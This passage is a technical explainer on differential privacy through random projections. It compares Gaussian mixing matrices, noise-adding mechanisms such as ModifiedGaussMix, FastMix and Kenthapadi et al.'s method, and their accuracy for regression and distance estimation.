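The proof is short because the Rényi divergence between two normal distributions has an exact formula. Algebra with determinants reduces it to a function of the leverage h alone, which increases with h, so the worst case is the largest possible leverage, C²/λ_min = 1/γ. The proof requires α to be below γ because the g² term in the privacy loss makes very large losses, though rare, likely enough that high powers of the likelihood ratio have an infinite average.

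Lemma 1 requires a much smaller λ_min than earlier bounds. With k = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it requires at least 36C². A 2019 bound by Or Sheffet, which Lev and colleagues use for comparison, requires about 127C², and the 2012 network theorem requires about 1,730C². In a network, C² is 2 because a friendship's row has a squared length of 2, so Lemma 1 requires a λ_min of at least 72. A group of people who each know several hundred of the others could meet this requirement.

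The lemma uses only one inequality, h ≤ C²/λ_min, which is exact for some tables. For example, a hospital table might have a column for each ward, with a 1 in the column of the patient's ward. XᵀX then has the ward sizes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so λ_min is the size of the smallest ward. A patient in that ward has a leverage of exactly 1/λ_min, so the Rényi bound for this patient cannot be improved. Lev and colleagues give the example XᵀX = C²I, which corresponds to wards with one patient each. This example needs added noise, because without it γ = 1 and the patient has no protection.

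In realistic tables the condition is still hard to meet. For 500 published rows, Lemma 1 requires a λ_min of about 71C² at the same ε and δ. In a table with 10,000 patients and 50 attributes, λ_min cannot exceed 200C², so the data would have to be spread almost evenly over all 50 directions. Medical attributes are usually correlated, which leaves little spread in some directions. C must also be at least the length of the longest record that could occur, so the possibility of one patient with extreme values makes the condition harder to meet for the entire table.

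### One vector instead of a table

The other exception is the single-column case of the projection MV, which Hu and colleagues study. The output is Mv, where v is a vector computed from the data and M = ZZᵀ/k for a secret Gaussian Z. Their Theorem 1 assumes that v has length 1 and that the vectors v and v′ from neighbouring data sets have an inner product of at least ρ, where ρ is close to 1, so one person's data can turn the vector only slightly.

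Even then, the possible outputs for v and v′ don't overlap completely. The inner product of v with Mv equals the squared length of Zᵀv divided by k, so it is positive with probability 1. An output whose inner product with v′ is negative therefore can't have come from the data that give v′. The theorem includes the probability of such outputs in δ. For all other outputs, the privacy loss depends on the output's length and on the ratio of its inner products with v′ and v, which is close to 1 when v and v′ are well aligned.

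The bound on the remaining loss, for k below d, is

ε ≤ ((d − k + 1)/2) · ln(ρ + K) + (κ/2) · (1/(ρ − K) − 1), with K = t√((1 − ρ²)/k).

Here t is a high quantile of Student's t-distribution with k degrees of freedom, and κ is a high quantile of the chi-square distribution with d + k − 1 degrees of freedom. Both are high enough that δ covers the probability of exceeding them. In addition, ρ must be larger than K.

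The bound is useful when v is an average over many people. Suppose 10,000 people each contribute a vector of 768 numbers with length at most 1, and the average always has length at least 0.5. Replacing one person moves the average by at most 0.0002, and Hu and colleagues show that ρ is then at least 1 − 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. With k = 16 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives an ε of about 1.1. The actual protection is better because the formula adds the worst cases of its two terms, which can't occur in the same output. The first requires the ratio of inner products to be above 1, and the second requires it to be below 1. Analyzing the two terms together shows that the loss stays below about 0.15 with nearly the same δ.

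The minimum length of 0.5 is a condition on the data, like the one on λ_min. If people's vectors nearly cancel out, their average is close to zero, and a single person's vector can turn it in almost any direction.

The published vector Mv is a poor approximation of the true vector v. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about √(k/(d + k)), which is 0.14 in the example, so they are almost at right angles. For k below d, where the formula applies, the cosine stays under about 0.71. Hu and colleagues propose, among other uses, publishing an average embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of a set of documents, for use in search. They expect the search rankings to be preserved when k is moderately large.

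They also propose a training method that draws M once and multiplies the gradient by it at every step. Theorem 1 covers only the first step. If an observer sees the projected gradients from several steps, they form a matrix MV with more than one column, and Proposition 2 rules out a privacy guarantee without noise for such matrices.

### Why the entries must be normal

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma also holds for a matrix of independent random signs, +1 or −1 with equal probability, which is easier to generate and takes less memory to store than a Gaussian matrix. But a secret sign matrix fails to protect privacy even on data that a secret Gaussian matrix would protect very well.

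If the secret matrix has random signs instead of Gaussian entries, each published number for the column with m ones is a sum of m signs, which is even when m is even and odd when m is odd. With a million ones, every published number is even, and with a million and one, every number is odd. An observer can therefore tell from a single number which data set was used, so the projection is not (ε, δ)-differentially private for any finite ε and any δ below 1, however large m is.

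The result holds even though a histogram of the sums would look the same for both data sets, since by the central limit theorem a sum of a million signs is very close to normal. Differential privacy compares the probabilities of every set of outputs, including the set of even numbers, and two distributions can look alike on a histogram without having a single value in common.

Some sparse matrices contain zeros as well as signs, which makes multiplication faster. A well-known version by Dimitris Achlioptas uses 0 with probability 2/3 and +√3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. The zeros remove the parity pattern, but other patterns remain. Suppose everyone else's entry in a column is a whole number and Alice's is 0.5. After division by √3, a published number is whole exactly when her random weight is zero. With 100 rows, the chance that all her weights are zero is about 2.5 in 10¹⁸.

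Blocki and colleagues asked whether the faster projection matrices in the literature also preserve differential privacy. *Randomness Efficient Fast-Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform with Applications in Differential Privacy* (Upadhyay, 2014) shows that four of them do not: those of Ailon and Liberty; Dasgupta, Kumar and Sarlós; Kane and Nelson; and Nelson, Price and Wootters. For each one, Upadhyay constructs two neighbouring tables whose projections an observer can tell apart. These tables can have arbitrarily large singular values, so a secret Gaussian matrix would protect them.

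In the theorem, the observer succeeds with probability 1/poly(n), which may shrink like a power of n, while the paper's introduction mentions a constant probability. This matters because a test that succeeds with probability p and never gives a false alarm rules out only values of δ below p. For the matrix by Kane and Nelson, however, a simple pair of tables shows that privacy fails completely. In the first table, each person has the value 1,000 in their own column and 0 elsewhere. The second is the same except that Bob's record has a 1 in Alice's column. Each column of the matrix has the same number of non-zero entries, all equal to +1 or −1 up to a common factor. Without Bob's change, every published number in Alice's column is 0 or ±1,000. With it, some are always ±1, ±999 or ±1,001. A Gaussian matrix with 100 rows would have an average loss of 0.00005 on the same pair.

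Upadhyay also constructs a private matrix that is fast to multiply by. It applies random signs and a Hadamard transform, which spreads each input value evenly over many outputs, then shuffles the results and multiplies them by a sparse matrix with Gaussian entries. The proof again requires large singular values, and k must stay below roughly the square root of n.

Computers can't produce exact normal numbers, only values from a finite list. Upadhyay cites work by Ilya Mironov that used this limitation in a practical attack on differentially private software. The proofs for secret Gaussian matrices assume exact arithmetic, so an implementation has to ensure that the last digits don't reveal information that should stay private, the way parity does for random signs.

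### Testing the condition

The theorems guarantee privacy only for data that meet the condition. Sometimes public knowledge is enough to show that they do. For example, if the law requires at least 40 patients in every ward, we know that the ward table meets the condition without looking at it.

Otherwise the hospital has to examine the data, and the result can reveal whether someone is in it. Suppose it publishes SX only if the smallest ward has at least 36 patients. If that ward has 36 patients including Alice, the hospital publishes, and without her it refuses. An observer who knows the other patients can then tell from a refusal that she isn't there. The decision to publish is part of the output, and it has probability 1 under one data set and 0 under its neighbour.

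The remedy is to test a noisy version of λ_min. Removing one record lowers λ_min by at most C², so its sensitivity is C² and the Gaussian mechanism applies. Lev and colleagues add normal noise to λ_min and then subtract a safety margin of about five standard deviations, so that the estimate exceeds the true value with probability at most δ/3. Blocki and colleagues suggest a similar step, in which the data owner checks that the smallest singular value is above 10w, publishes it with a little noise, and then publishes the projection. For a complete guarantee, the decision to publish must depend on the noisy value, not the true one. Hu and colleagues refer to a general method of this kind, propose-test-release, which Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei introduced in 2009.

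Testing uses up part of the privacy budget. With k = 100, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a total ε of 1 split evenly between the test and the projection, the projection needs a λ_min of 71C² by Lemma 1, and the safety margin adds about 51C². A table with a λ_min of 122C² passes the test half the time, and one with 146C² passes 99% of the time. If the condition were public knowledge, 36C² would be enough. When a table fails, the data owner can still publish a projection by adding noise or altering the data until the condition holds.

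## How added noise or altered data restores the guarantee

With a secret Gaussian mixing matrix, adding noise to the projection has the same effect on the output as altering the table before projecting it. The title *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform Itself Preserves Differential Privacy* can therefore be right, even though some projections without noise reveal a person with certainty.

### Appended rows act as noise

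Suppose a hospital adds d invented patients to the bottom of its table X. Each has the value σ in one attribute and 0 in all the others, so the new rows form σ times the identity matrix I. To mix the longer table, the hospital needs a random matrix with d extra columns. If we call the extra columns ξ, the multiplication splits into two parts:

[S, ξ] · [X; σI] = SX + σξ,

where the semicolon means that σI sits below X. The entries of ξ are independent standard normal numbers, so the output is exactly SX plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in every published number.

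The invented patients turn XᵀX into XᵀX + σ²I, which raises every eigenvalue by σ². Lemma 1 of Lev and colleagues therefore applies to any table where λ_min + σ² is at least γC², where C is the maximum length of a record and γ is the ratio that the chosen ε requires. A table with no data in some direction qualifies if σ is at least C√γ. In the rare-disease column, where Alice supplied all the data, noise with a variance of 40 hides her as well as would 40 other patients with the disease.

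### The graph algorithm of 2012

Blocki and colleagues alter the data in a less obvious way. Their algorithm publishes a summary of a friendship network with n people, from which anyone can estimate how many friendships connect a group to everyone else. (Computer scientists call this a cut query.) The data owner chooses a relative error η and a failure probability ν, and then:

1. computes k and w from the formulas in the last section;
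2. gives each pair of friends a weight of 1 and every other pair a weight of w/n;
3. builds the friendship table with the square roots of these weights in place of the ones, and multiplies it by a secret Gaussian matrix with k rows;
4. multiplies the transpose of the result by the result, divides by k, and publishes this n × n matrix.

No step adds noise. The abstract describes the change in step 2 as a "small, deterministic and public alteration of the input". This change adds a weak tie between every pair of people, which raises every eigenvalue to at least w, except the one for the all-ones direction, which reveals nothing.

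The output nevertheless has the same distribution as a noisy projection. Each row of the projection in step 3 is a normal vector with mean zero, so its covariance determines its distribution. Write L for the matrix XᵀX of the original friendship table, and K for the same matrix when everyone is friends with everyone. The altered table has covariance

(1 − w/n)L + (w/n)K.

Covariances add when independent normal vectors are summed, so the row is distributed like a row of the original projection multiplied by √(1 − w/n), plus independent normal noise with covariance (w/n)K. This noise can be generated by drawing a standard normal number for each person, subtracting the average of all n numbers, and multiplying by √w. Subtracting the average makes the noise slightly correlated between people and makes it add up to zero, as the projected friendships do.

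The title is accurate about the projection of the altered network, but the alteration serves the same purpose as adding noise with a standard deviation of about √w.

That noise is large. With η = 0.2, ν = 0.05, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, k is 738 and w is about 10,500. The proofs assume that w is less than half of n, so the network needs more than about 21,000 people. In a network of 100,000, the published number for someone with 200 friends has a variance of about 180 from the friendships and about 10,500 from the noise.

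Most of this comes from the 2012 proof, not from the method. Lemma 1 of Lev and colleagues also applies to the altered network if we leave out the all-ones direction. Since C² is 2 for a network, γ is w/2. Their simplified formula,

ε ≤ k/(2γ²) + √(2k ln(1/δ))/γ,

then requires a w of roughly 270, and the exact form of the lemma lowers this to about 170. At w = 270, a network of 540 people is large enough.

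Blocki and colleagues treat general tables similarly. They subtract the column averages and replace each singular value s with √(s² + w²), which turns XᵀX into XᵀX + w²I. Projecting this altered table gives the same distribution as projecting the centered table and adding independent noise of standard deviation w to every entry. With the same η, ν, ε and δ, the constant for general tables gives a w of about 31,700, but this version protects a small change to a record of any length.

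### Reading the answer from the output

Unlike with the usual Gaussian mechanism, the analyst gets an answer from a noisy projection by averaging the squares of the published numbers. Adding noise of variance σ² raises the average square by σ². Because σ² is public, the analyst can subtract it, leaving only the random variation around that average as error.

To estimate the number of friendships between a group of s people and the rest of the network, an analyst adds up the entries of the published matrix whose row and column both belong to the group. On average, this total is (1 − w/n) times the true count plus w·s(n − s)/n, so the analyst subtracts w·s(n − s)/n and divides by 1 − w/n. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, the total is within a fraction η of its average with probability at least 1 − ν, in which case the estimate is off by at most η times the true count plus an additive error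 τ, which is at most 2ηws.

For a school of 100 pupils in the network of 100,000, the additive error can reach 234,000 friendships at w = 10,500. If every pupil has 200 friends, the true count is at most 20,000, so the estimate is useless. At w = 270, the additive error is at most 5,400. The lemma's constant is also larger than necessary, and the actual error stays below about half of these limits 95% of the time.

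Blocki and colleagues compare their algorithm with randomised response, which publishes a yes-or-no answer for every pair of people after randomly flipping some of the answers. The error of randomised response grows with √(s(n − s)) and the error of their algorithm grows with s, so they conclude that theirs is better for small groups. How small depends on the constants. At ε = 1, the standard version of randomised response gives a wrong answer for 27% of the pairs, and its estimate for the school is within about 5,900 of the truth 95% of the time. With w = 10,500, the projection has a smaller additive error than randomised response only if the group is less than about 1/320,000 of the network. With w = 270, the threshold is about 1/215, and the school falls below it.

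The same paper gives a simpler example, which obscures the link between altering data and adding noise. Blocki and colleagues note that appending w ones to a yes-or-no column amounts to adding normal noise, and they reject this as worse than the ordinary Gaussian mechanism. They prefer to change every 0 in the column to √(w/n), where n is the number of rows. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a 1, and w is 100. Each 0 becomes 0.1, and a published number has variance 1,000 + 9,000 × 0.01 = 1,090. Scaling the original column by √0.99 and adding noise of variance 100 gives the same variance, 990 + 100. In both cases the analyst can estimate the number of ones by averaging the squares of the published numbers, subtracting 100 and dividing by 0.99. The improvement Blocki and colleagues describe comes from this calculation, which works equally well with appended ones, except that no division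 is needed.

A noisy projection with very many rows is nearly equivalent to adding normal noise directly to XᵀX, the method Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2014 under the name Analyze Gauss. If the data owner adds enough noise to protect a count at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ whatever the data, the noise alone gives the count an error with a standard deviation of about 5.1 for k = 100 rows and 4.4 for k = 738. As k grows, this standard deviation approaches 3.73, the error of the Gaussian mechanism. The projection adds an error proportional to the true count, and this error also shrinks as k grows.

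### Adding only the missing noise

Full noise protects every table but wastes accuracy on tables that already have plenty of data in every direction. Lev and colleagues propose a procedure, ModifiedGaussMix, that measures how much protection the data provide and adds only the rest. The data owner chooses k and a target γ above 2.5, and then:

1. estimates λ_min with the noisy test from the last section, using a safety margin of √(2 ln(3/δ)) standard deviations, and replaces a negative result with zero;
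2. sets σ² to γC² minus this estimate, or to zero if the estimate is larger than γC²;
3. publishes SX + σξ.

The data owner can also publish σ, because it depends on the data only through the private estimate.

Suppose k = 100, δ = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 49. If public information guarantees that λ_min is at least 49C², the hospital can publish SX without noise, and ε is about 0.69. If λ_min might be zero, adding noise with a standard deviation of 7C to every published number gives the same ε, and neither case requires a test of λ_min.

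The test is for tables in between, and it uses more than half of the total ε. Lev and colleagues suggest giving the noise in step 1 a standard deviation of (γ/√k)C², or 4.9C² here. The margin is then about 25C². A table with a λ_min of 60C² gets an estimate of about 35C², so the procedure adds noise with a standard deviation of about 3.7C. The test uses an ε of about 1.03. The release uses another 0.75, slightly more than before because it gets only a third of δ, and the total is about 1.8.

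A hospital that skipped the test and spent all of this ε on the release would need noise of only about 4.6C. At these settings, the test therefore pays off only for tables with a λ_min above roughly 53C². (If γ is no larger than the factor √(2 ln(3/δ)) in step 1, the procedure skips the test and adds full noise. The paper prints a standard deviation of γC for that case, although C√γ is enough.)

An earlier procedure, from Sheffet's *Differentially Private Ordinary Least Squares* (2015), privately tests the smallest singular value and then projects either the unaltered table or the table with w times the identity matrix appended. With k = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a table needs a λ_min of about 680C² to be projected without added noise, and any other table gets noise with a standard deviation of 25C. The tests in the last section needed only about 122C² at the same total ε, although Sheffet's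 guarantee also covers replacing one record with another.

### Regression on a projected table

These procedures are mainly used for linear regression, which predicts one column Y, such as blood pressure, from the other columns X by finding the weights θ that minimize the total squared error ‖Y − Xθ‖². The best weights depend only on XᵀX and XᵀY, and a mixing projection of the joint table (X, Y) approximately preserves both.

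Adding noise to the projection corresponds to ridge regression, which statisticians already use to keep solutions stable by penalising large weights. Sheffet (2015), in *Private Approximations of the 2nd-Moment Matrix Using Existing Techniques in Linear Regression*, appends w times the identity matrix to the joint table. The added rows increase the squared error by w²‖θ‖² plus a constant, so minimising the total is ridge regression. Sheffet chooses the penalty to satisfy differential privacy, whereas statisticians usually choose it to improve predictions.

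An analyst can use one release for many regressions, choosing any column as the one to predict. Analyze Gauss can return a matrix with negative eigenvalues, which no real table could produce, and regressions on it can go badly wrong. By contrast, the matrix computed from a projection always has non-negative eigenvalues if the noise term is kept.

Sheffet also uses projected tables to compute confidence intervals, which show whether an attribute is related to the outcome. In his experiments, the usual test statistics computed from the projection indicated a relationship only when the sample was large enough to give very strong evidence. The same statistics computed from the output of Analyze Gauss sometimes indicated relationships that did not exist.

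Sheffet points out that regression is awkward for this approach because the joint table has very little data in one direction when X predicts Y well. Multiplying the joint table by the vector of best weights θ* followed by −1 gives the prediction errors with reversed signs, so λ_min of the joint table is at most the total squared error divided by 1 + ‖θ*‖².

For example, suppose predictions for 10,000 patients have a typical error of 0.05, and each record in X and each value in Y has length at most 1. The total squared error is 25, so λ_min is at most 25. Records in the joint table can have a squared length of up to 2, so γ = 49 requires λ_min to be at least 98. The accurate predictions keep λ_min below this threshold, so the table needs noise.

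In 2025, Lev and colleagues introduced linear mixing, which applies ModifiedGaussMix to the joint table and solves the regression on the result. They compared it with Sheffet's algorithm and with AdaSSP, a leading method that Yu-Xiang Wang published in 2018. AdaSSP adds normal noise directly to XᵀX and XᵀY and uses a private estimate of λ_min to choose a ridge penalty. Over 250 runs, linear mixing had lower average prediction errors than both on the four data sets in the main comparison, two real and two synthetic. Sheffet's algorithm also improved when they recalculated its noise with Lemma 1.

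They extended the method to logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, by approximating its loss with a quadratic. On image data it was faster and more accurate than objective perturbation, a standard private method. The privacy accounting does not cover two steps in these experiments. The researchers scaled the records by the length of the longest one in the training data, and for logistic regression they chose k by trying several values on the same task.

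Later work by the same group narrowed the claim about linear regression. In *Near-Optimal Private Linear Regression via Iterative Hessian Mixing*, Lev, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) tested 33 real data sets and found that linear mixing beats AdaSSP only when the prediction errors are small, X has little data in some direction, and neither the weights nor the range of Y is much smaller than 1. The data sets they list as suited to linear mixing include a crime data set, apparently one of the two real ones from the main comparison in 2025.

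Iterative Hessian Mixing, their new method, projects only X. It starts with all weights at zero and repeats three steps, usually three times:

1. Mix X with a fresh secret Gaussian matrix and add the missing noise, to get a private estimate of XᵀX.
2. Compute the current prediction errors, limit the size of each one, multiply by Xᵀ, and add normal noise.
3. Use the estimate from step 1 to turn the result of step 2 into a correction to the weights.

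In the experiments, half of ε went to the projections and the test of λ_min, and the other half to the noise in step 2. Because the projection leaves out Y, the noise in step 1 depends on λ_min of X alone, which can be large even when the predictions are nearly perfect. An imprecise projection only makes each correction somewhat inexact, and later rounds reduce the remaining error.

Across the data sets, with ε between 0.1 and 10, the method matched or beat both AdaSSP and linear mixing. The theoretical bound for AdaSSP grows with √(d · ln(1/ϱ)), where d is the number of attributes and ϱ is the probability that the accuracy guarantee fails. The new bound replaces the product under the square root with the largest of d, ln(1/ϱ) and a third quantity that depends on how unevenly the data are spread. With 50 attributes and ϱ = 10⁻⁶, AdaSSP's square root is 3.7 times as large as the new one, provided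 the third quantity is small. Both bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors, so the experiments are better evidence of the practical gain.

### A faster mixing mechanism

A dense Gaussian matrix is slow to apply. Computing SX takes about n·k·d multiplications, and since k has to be at least about d, this is often no faster than solving the regression directly. The last section showed that several faster matrices fail to protect privacy even on tables with large singular values. In May 2026, Lev and colleagues introduced FastMix, which uses a fast matrix but does not rely on it for privacy.

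FastMix first compresses the n rows of the data table X to k₂ rows with a public matrix F. The recommended F flips the signs of rows at random, applies a Hadamard transform and keeps a random sample of the resulting rows. FastMix then mixes the compressed table FX with a small secret Gaussian matrix and adds normal noise. The privacy proof treats F as fixed and known, so only the Gaussian matrix and the noise protect the data.

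The theorem has three conditions. Every record must have length at most 1, every column of F must have length at most 1, and the ratio

γ = (λ_min(FX) + σ²)/(1 + 2m)

must be greater than 25/8. The number m measures how much F blends people's records together. If F preserved all inner products exactly, m would be 0 and Lemma 1 of the 2025 paper would apply to FX. In practice, the compressed table contains small overlaps between Alice's record and everyone else's, and these disappear too when she leaves. The factor 1 + 2m allows for the larger change. If m is 0.5, the required total of λ_min and σ² doubles.

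Both m and λ_min depend on the data, so FastMix estimates them privately with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than normal noise, and adds safety margins as ModifiedGaussMix does. It then adds only the noise still needed. Lev and colleagues calculate that FastMix typically needs less than a hundredth of the noise variance that Upadhyay's fast matrix from 2014 requires.

In tests on six large data sets, Iterative Hessian Mixing with FastMix ran 2.3 to 3.1 times as fast as the original at the smallest k₂ tried and 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast at the largest. A larger k₂ slows the computation but keeps m smaller, so the results are more accurate.

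FastMix's loss of accuracy depends on the data. On a synthetic table with data spread almost evenly over all directions, it was as accurate as the original method, and more accurate at some values of ε. The researchers suggest that the added noise had a stabilising effect there, like a ridge penalty. On a data set of Black Friday purchases, FastMix was less accurate than the original method, even at larger values of ε. The largest eigenvalue of XᵀX for that data set is about 40,000, and m can grow with its square root, about 200. If F distorts the data by 5%, the theory allows m to reach 5, and the noise variance may then have to be 11 times as large. FastMix was much less accurate at practical values of ε when applied to the joint table (X, Y), as in linear mixing.

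## Publishing the matrix and adding noise to each projected record

Grouping similar patients, or finding the patients most like a given one, requires XP, the projection of each record. Blocki and colleagues rely on a secret matrix, but the mechanism Kenthapadi and colleagues published in 2013 makes the matrix public and relies only on added noise for privacy.

### The mechanism and its proof

The table X holds yes-or-no attributes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The data owner takes four steps:

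1. Draw a random d × k matrix P, scaled so that it preserves squared lengths on average.
2. Compute XP.
3. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number.
4. Publish the noisy table together with P.

The necessary noise depends on w₂(P), the length of the longest row of P. For any δ below 1/2, the release is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

σ ≥ w₂(P) · √(2(ln(1/(2δ)) + ε)) / ε.

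Neighbouring data sets here differ in one attribute of one person. Changing Alice's diabetes entry shifts her row of XP by the diabetes row of P, so the sensitivity is w₂(P).

If every entry of P is +1/√k or −1/√k, each row has length exactly 1. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is then about 4.86. This σ doesn't depend on k, so each published number needs the same amount of noise whether there are 10 columns or 1,000.

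The proof shows why. Rotating normal noise doesn't change its distribution, so we can rotate the coordinates of Alice's row until the whole change lies along the first axis. The other k − 1 coordinates of her published row then have the same distribution whether or not she has diabetes, so only the first can reveal it. That coordinate is normal, and its mean moves by at most w = w₂(P).

The ratio of the two likelihoods is at most exp((w² + 2wR)/(2σ²)) for outputs below a cutoff at a distance R beyond the shifted mean. Outputs above the cutoff have a total probability of at most ½·exp(−R²/(2σ²)). The condition on σ guarantees that some R keeps the ratio below e^ε and the probability below δ. In the example, R = 22.6 works.

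Without noise, an observer who knew P and everything else about Alice could tell with certainty whether she has diabetes. With noise, the observer's best test is to subtract the known part of her projected record and measure the remainder along the diabetes row of P. The result is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.86 and a mean of 0 or 1, depending on whether she has diabetes. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the observer guesses correctly about 54% of the time.

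A guarantee for whole records would prevent anyone from using the published rows to tell whether two people are similar, which is the reason for publishing them. Kenthapadi and colleagues acknowledge that, under the one-attribute guarantee, an observer may still be able to infer a fact about Alice if many of her attributes reflect it.

### What the noise does to distances

For yes-or-no records, the squared distance between two people is the number of attributes in which they differ. Call it D. Kenthapadi and colleagues estimate D by taking the squared distance between the two published rows and subtracting 2kσ², the average contribution of the noise. For k = 100 and σ = 4.86, they subtract about 4,730. The estimate is correct on average, and for a P with normal entries its variance is

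2D²/k + 8σ²D + 8σ⁴k.

The first term is the projection error, the middle term comes from multiplying the projection and the noise, and the last comes from the noise alone. The last term gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 670 even when D is zero.

Suppose two patients differ in 50 of 2,048 attributes. The estimate of D is 50 on average, but its standard deviation is about 676, so the estimate is negative almost half the time. For two patients who differ in 1,000 attributes, the standard deviation is about 810. An analyst can therefore barely distinguish a close pair from a distant one using the published table.

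Changing k helps only a little. A larger k reduces the projection error but adds more noise. The variance is smallest at k = D/(2σ²), where the standard deviation is 4σ√D. Even with this k, D has to be about 9,500 for the standard deviation to be 20% of D. The best k also depends on the distance being measured. Kenthapadi and colleagues suggest publishing several projections with different values of k, each using part of the privacy budget.

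### Comparison with simpler methods

A simpler method is to apply randomised response to the entries of X, flipping each with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), and to publish the full-length records. The analyst counts the attributes in which two published records differ and corrects for the flips. This method protects a single attribute with δ = 0.

For a fixed k, Kenthapadi and colleagues conclude that both methods are inaccurate when D is below about √k, the projection is better when D is between about √k and √(dk)/ε², and randomised response is better when D is larger. These limits leave out constants, and the comparison assumes that d is much larger than k(ln n)², which is about 13,000 when δ = 1/n = 10⁻⁵ and k = 100.

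The constants change the picture considerably. At ε = 1, the estimate from randomised response has a standard deviation of 2.29√d, whatever the distance:

| Number of attributes (d) | Randomised response | Projection, k = 100, for very close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 104 | 670 |
| 100,000 | 723 | 670 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,290 | 670 |

With 2,048 attributes, randomised response is more accurate at every distance. With a million attributes, the projection is more accurate for pairs that differ in fewer than about 11,400 attributes, which is close to the paper's upper limit of 10,000. The paper's lower limit of √k = 10 is much too optimistic, since the noise hides any distance below several hundred. Even if the data owner chooses the best k for each distance, the projection is more accurate only for pairs that differ in less than about 1.4% of their attributes.

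The data owner could also add noise to the squared distances. Changing one of Alice's attributes changes her squared distance to everyone else by 1, so the sensitivity is about √n. For 10,000 patients the noise has a standard deviation of about 486, lower than the projection's 670, but for 100,000 patients it is about 1,540. Noisy distances also cover only the people in the table, whereas publishing P lets a third party project its own record and compare it with the published rows.

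### How the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma enters the privacy proof

The proof doesn't need the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma when P is built from random signs, because every row then has length 1. Row lengths vary if the entries are normal. Row j is the projection of a vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, so a length-preservation bound limits how far the row's length is likely to be from 1.

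Kenthapadi and colleagues apply such a bound to all d rows at once. If k is larger than 2(ln d + ln(2/δ)), the length of the longest row exceeds 2 with probability below δ/2. They therefore choose the noise for a sensitivity of 2 and a failure probability of δ/2, and use the other half of δ to cover matrices with a row longer than 2. For d = 2,048 and δ = 10⁻⁵, k must be at least 40. Their simplified condition, σ ≥ 4√(ln(1/δ))/ε for ε below ln(1/δ), gives a noise level of 13.6 at ε = 1, nearly three times as much as random signs require.

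The lemma is more useful when a larger part of the record changes. Suppose ten of Alice's attributes change at once, a change of length √10, or about 3.2. Adding up the lengths of ten rows of P gives an upper bound of 10 on the length of the projected change. The lemma shows that a random projection at k = 100 rarely stretches a given vector by more than a factor of about 1.5, so the projected change is very likely shorter than 4.8. At σ = 4.86, using 4.8 instead of 10 reduces ε from about 10 to about 4.2.

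The factor of 1.5 applies to one pair of neighbouring data sets, chosen before P. A bound that must cover more pairs at once has to be larger. For a matrix with normal entries, d = 2,048 and k = 100:

| Changes that the bound must cover | Largest stretch |
|---|---|
| one change, chosen before P | 1.5 |
| every change of one attribute | 1.6 |
| every change of ten attributes | 2.3 |
| every possible change | 5.5 |

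The first three bounds hold except with probability 5 in a million. The last is 1 + √(d/k), the typical factor by which P stretches the direction it stretches most. Anyone who has P can find that direction with routine linear algebra.

The bound for a single pair is enough to satisfy the formal definition of differential privacy, which fixes both data sets before the mechanism draws any randomness, including P. The probability of drawing a bad matrix for that pair can therefore be part of δ. The argument fails if someone can choose a record after seeing P, because the pair is then no longer fixed in advance.

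This can happen in practice. Hospitals that project their own records and compare the results need the same P before any of them publishes anything, and they may use it for years. Suppose they choose σ = 5.8, which gives ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for any change of length 1 chosen in advance. If somebody adds a record of length 1 in the direction that P stretches most, the same noise guarantees only ε = 4.1 for that record.

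*Improved Differentially Private Euclidean Distance Approximation* (2022) criticises the use of δ to cover bad matrices even for single attributes. Once the data owner has drawn a bad P, some inputs are distinguishable in every release that uses it. The objection is sound, but at k = 100 the risk for single attributes is tiny, because the chance that any of 2,048 normal rows is longer than 2 is below 1 in 10³¹. The problem is much more serious for whole records, because every P stretches some directions by a factor of about 5.5.

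### Checking the matrix or clipping the projected records

One remedy is to measure the sensitivity of the actual matrix and choose σ accordingly. For single attributes, the data owner computes the length of each row, which takes about 205,000 multiplications for d = 2,048 and k = 100. For whole records, the data owner computes the largest factor by which P stretches any vector. Neither computation uses personal data, so neither weakens the privacy guarantee. Choosing σ this way makes the guarantee hold for any record, including one that somebody designs after seeing P, but for whole records it requires 3.7 times as much noise as the bound for a single pair.

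Clipping avoids most of that extra noise. The data owner projects each record, then shortens any projected row longer than a limit B to length B. Removing one person then changes the sum of the rows by at most B, for any P and any record. With B = 1.5 and records of length at most 1, a record designed so that P stretches it to length 5.5 is shortened to 1.5. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise standard deviation is 5.6, compared with 20.6 for the unclipped worst case.

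*Private Federated Learning with Autotuned Compression* (2023) uses clipping in this way. In federated learning, many devices train a model together, and each sends an update computed from its own data. Each device compresses its update with a random projection and clips the result to length at most B, and the server averages the clipped updates. Replacing one of n devices' data moves the average by at most 2B/n. The paper uses the projection's length preservation only in the accuracy proof, to show that clipping is unlikely to shorten any update if B is large enough. If the projection stretches an update beyond B, clipping may slightly reduce the model's accuracy, but the privacy guarantee still holds.

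Clipping works well for sums and averages, where noise is added once for the whole group, but it doesn't make estimates of distances between individuals accurate. Two records of length at most 1 have a squared distance of at most 4, while noise with standard deviation 5.6 in each coordinate gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 885 at k = 100.

Kohli and Blumenstock (2024), in *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy*, aim for a level of protection between protecting one attribute and protecting the whole record. They work with mobile phone data from Togo, where the government used predictions of poverty to decide who received emergency cash. They call two data sets neighbours if they differ in one person's record by a vector of length at most B. All records have length at most 1, so B = 2 covers any replacement and gives ordinary differential privacy.

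In a simulated national programme, using ordinary differential privacy at an ε of about 4 wrongly excluded 115,000 more poor people than using the original data. With B = 0.25, the increase was only 2,000, but this weaker guarantee hides Alice only among people whose records are very close to hers. Under Kohli and Blumenstock's conversion rule, ε = 4 at B = 0.25 corresponds to ε = 32 for arbitrary replacements, with a δ so large that the guarantee is meaningless.

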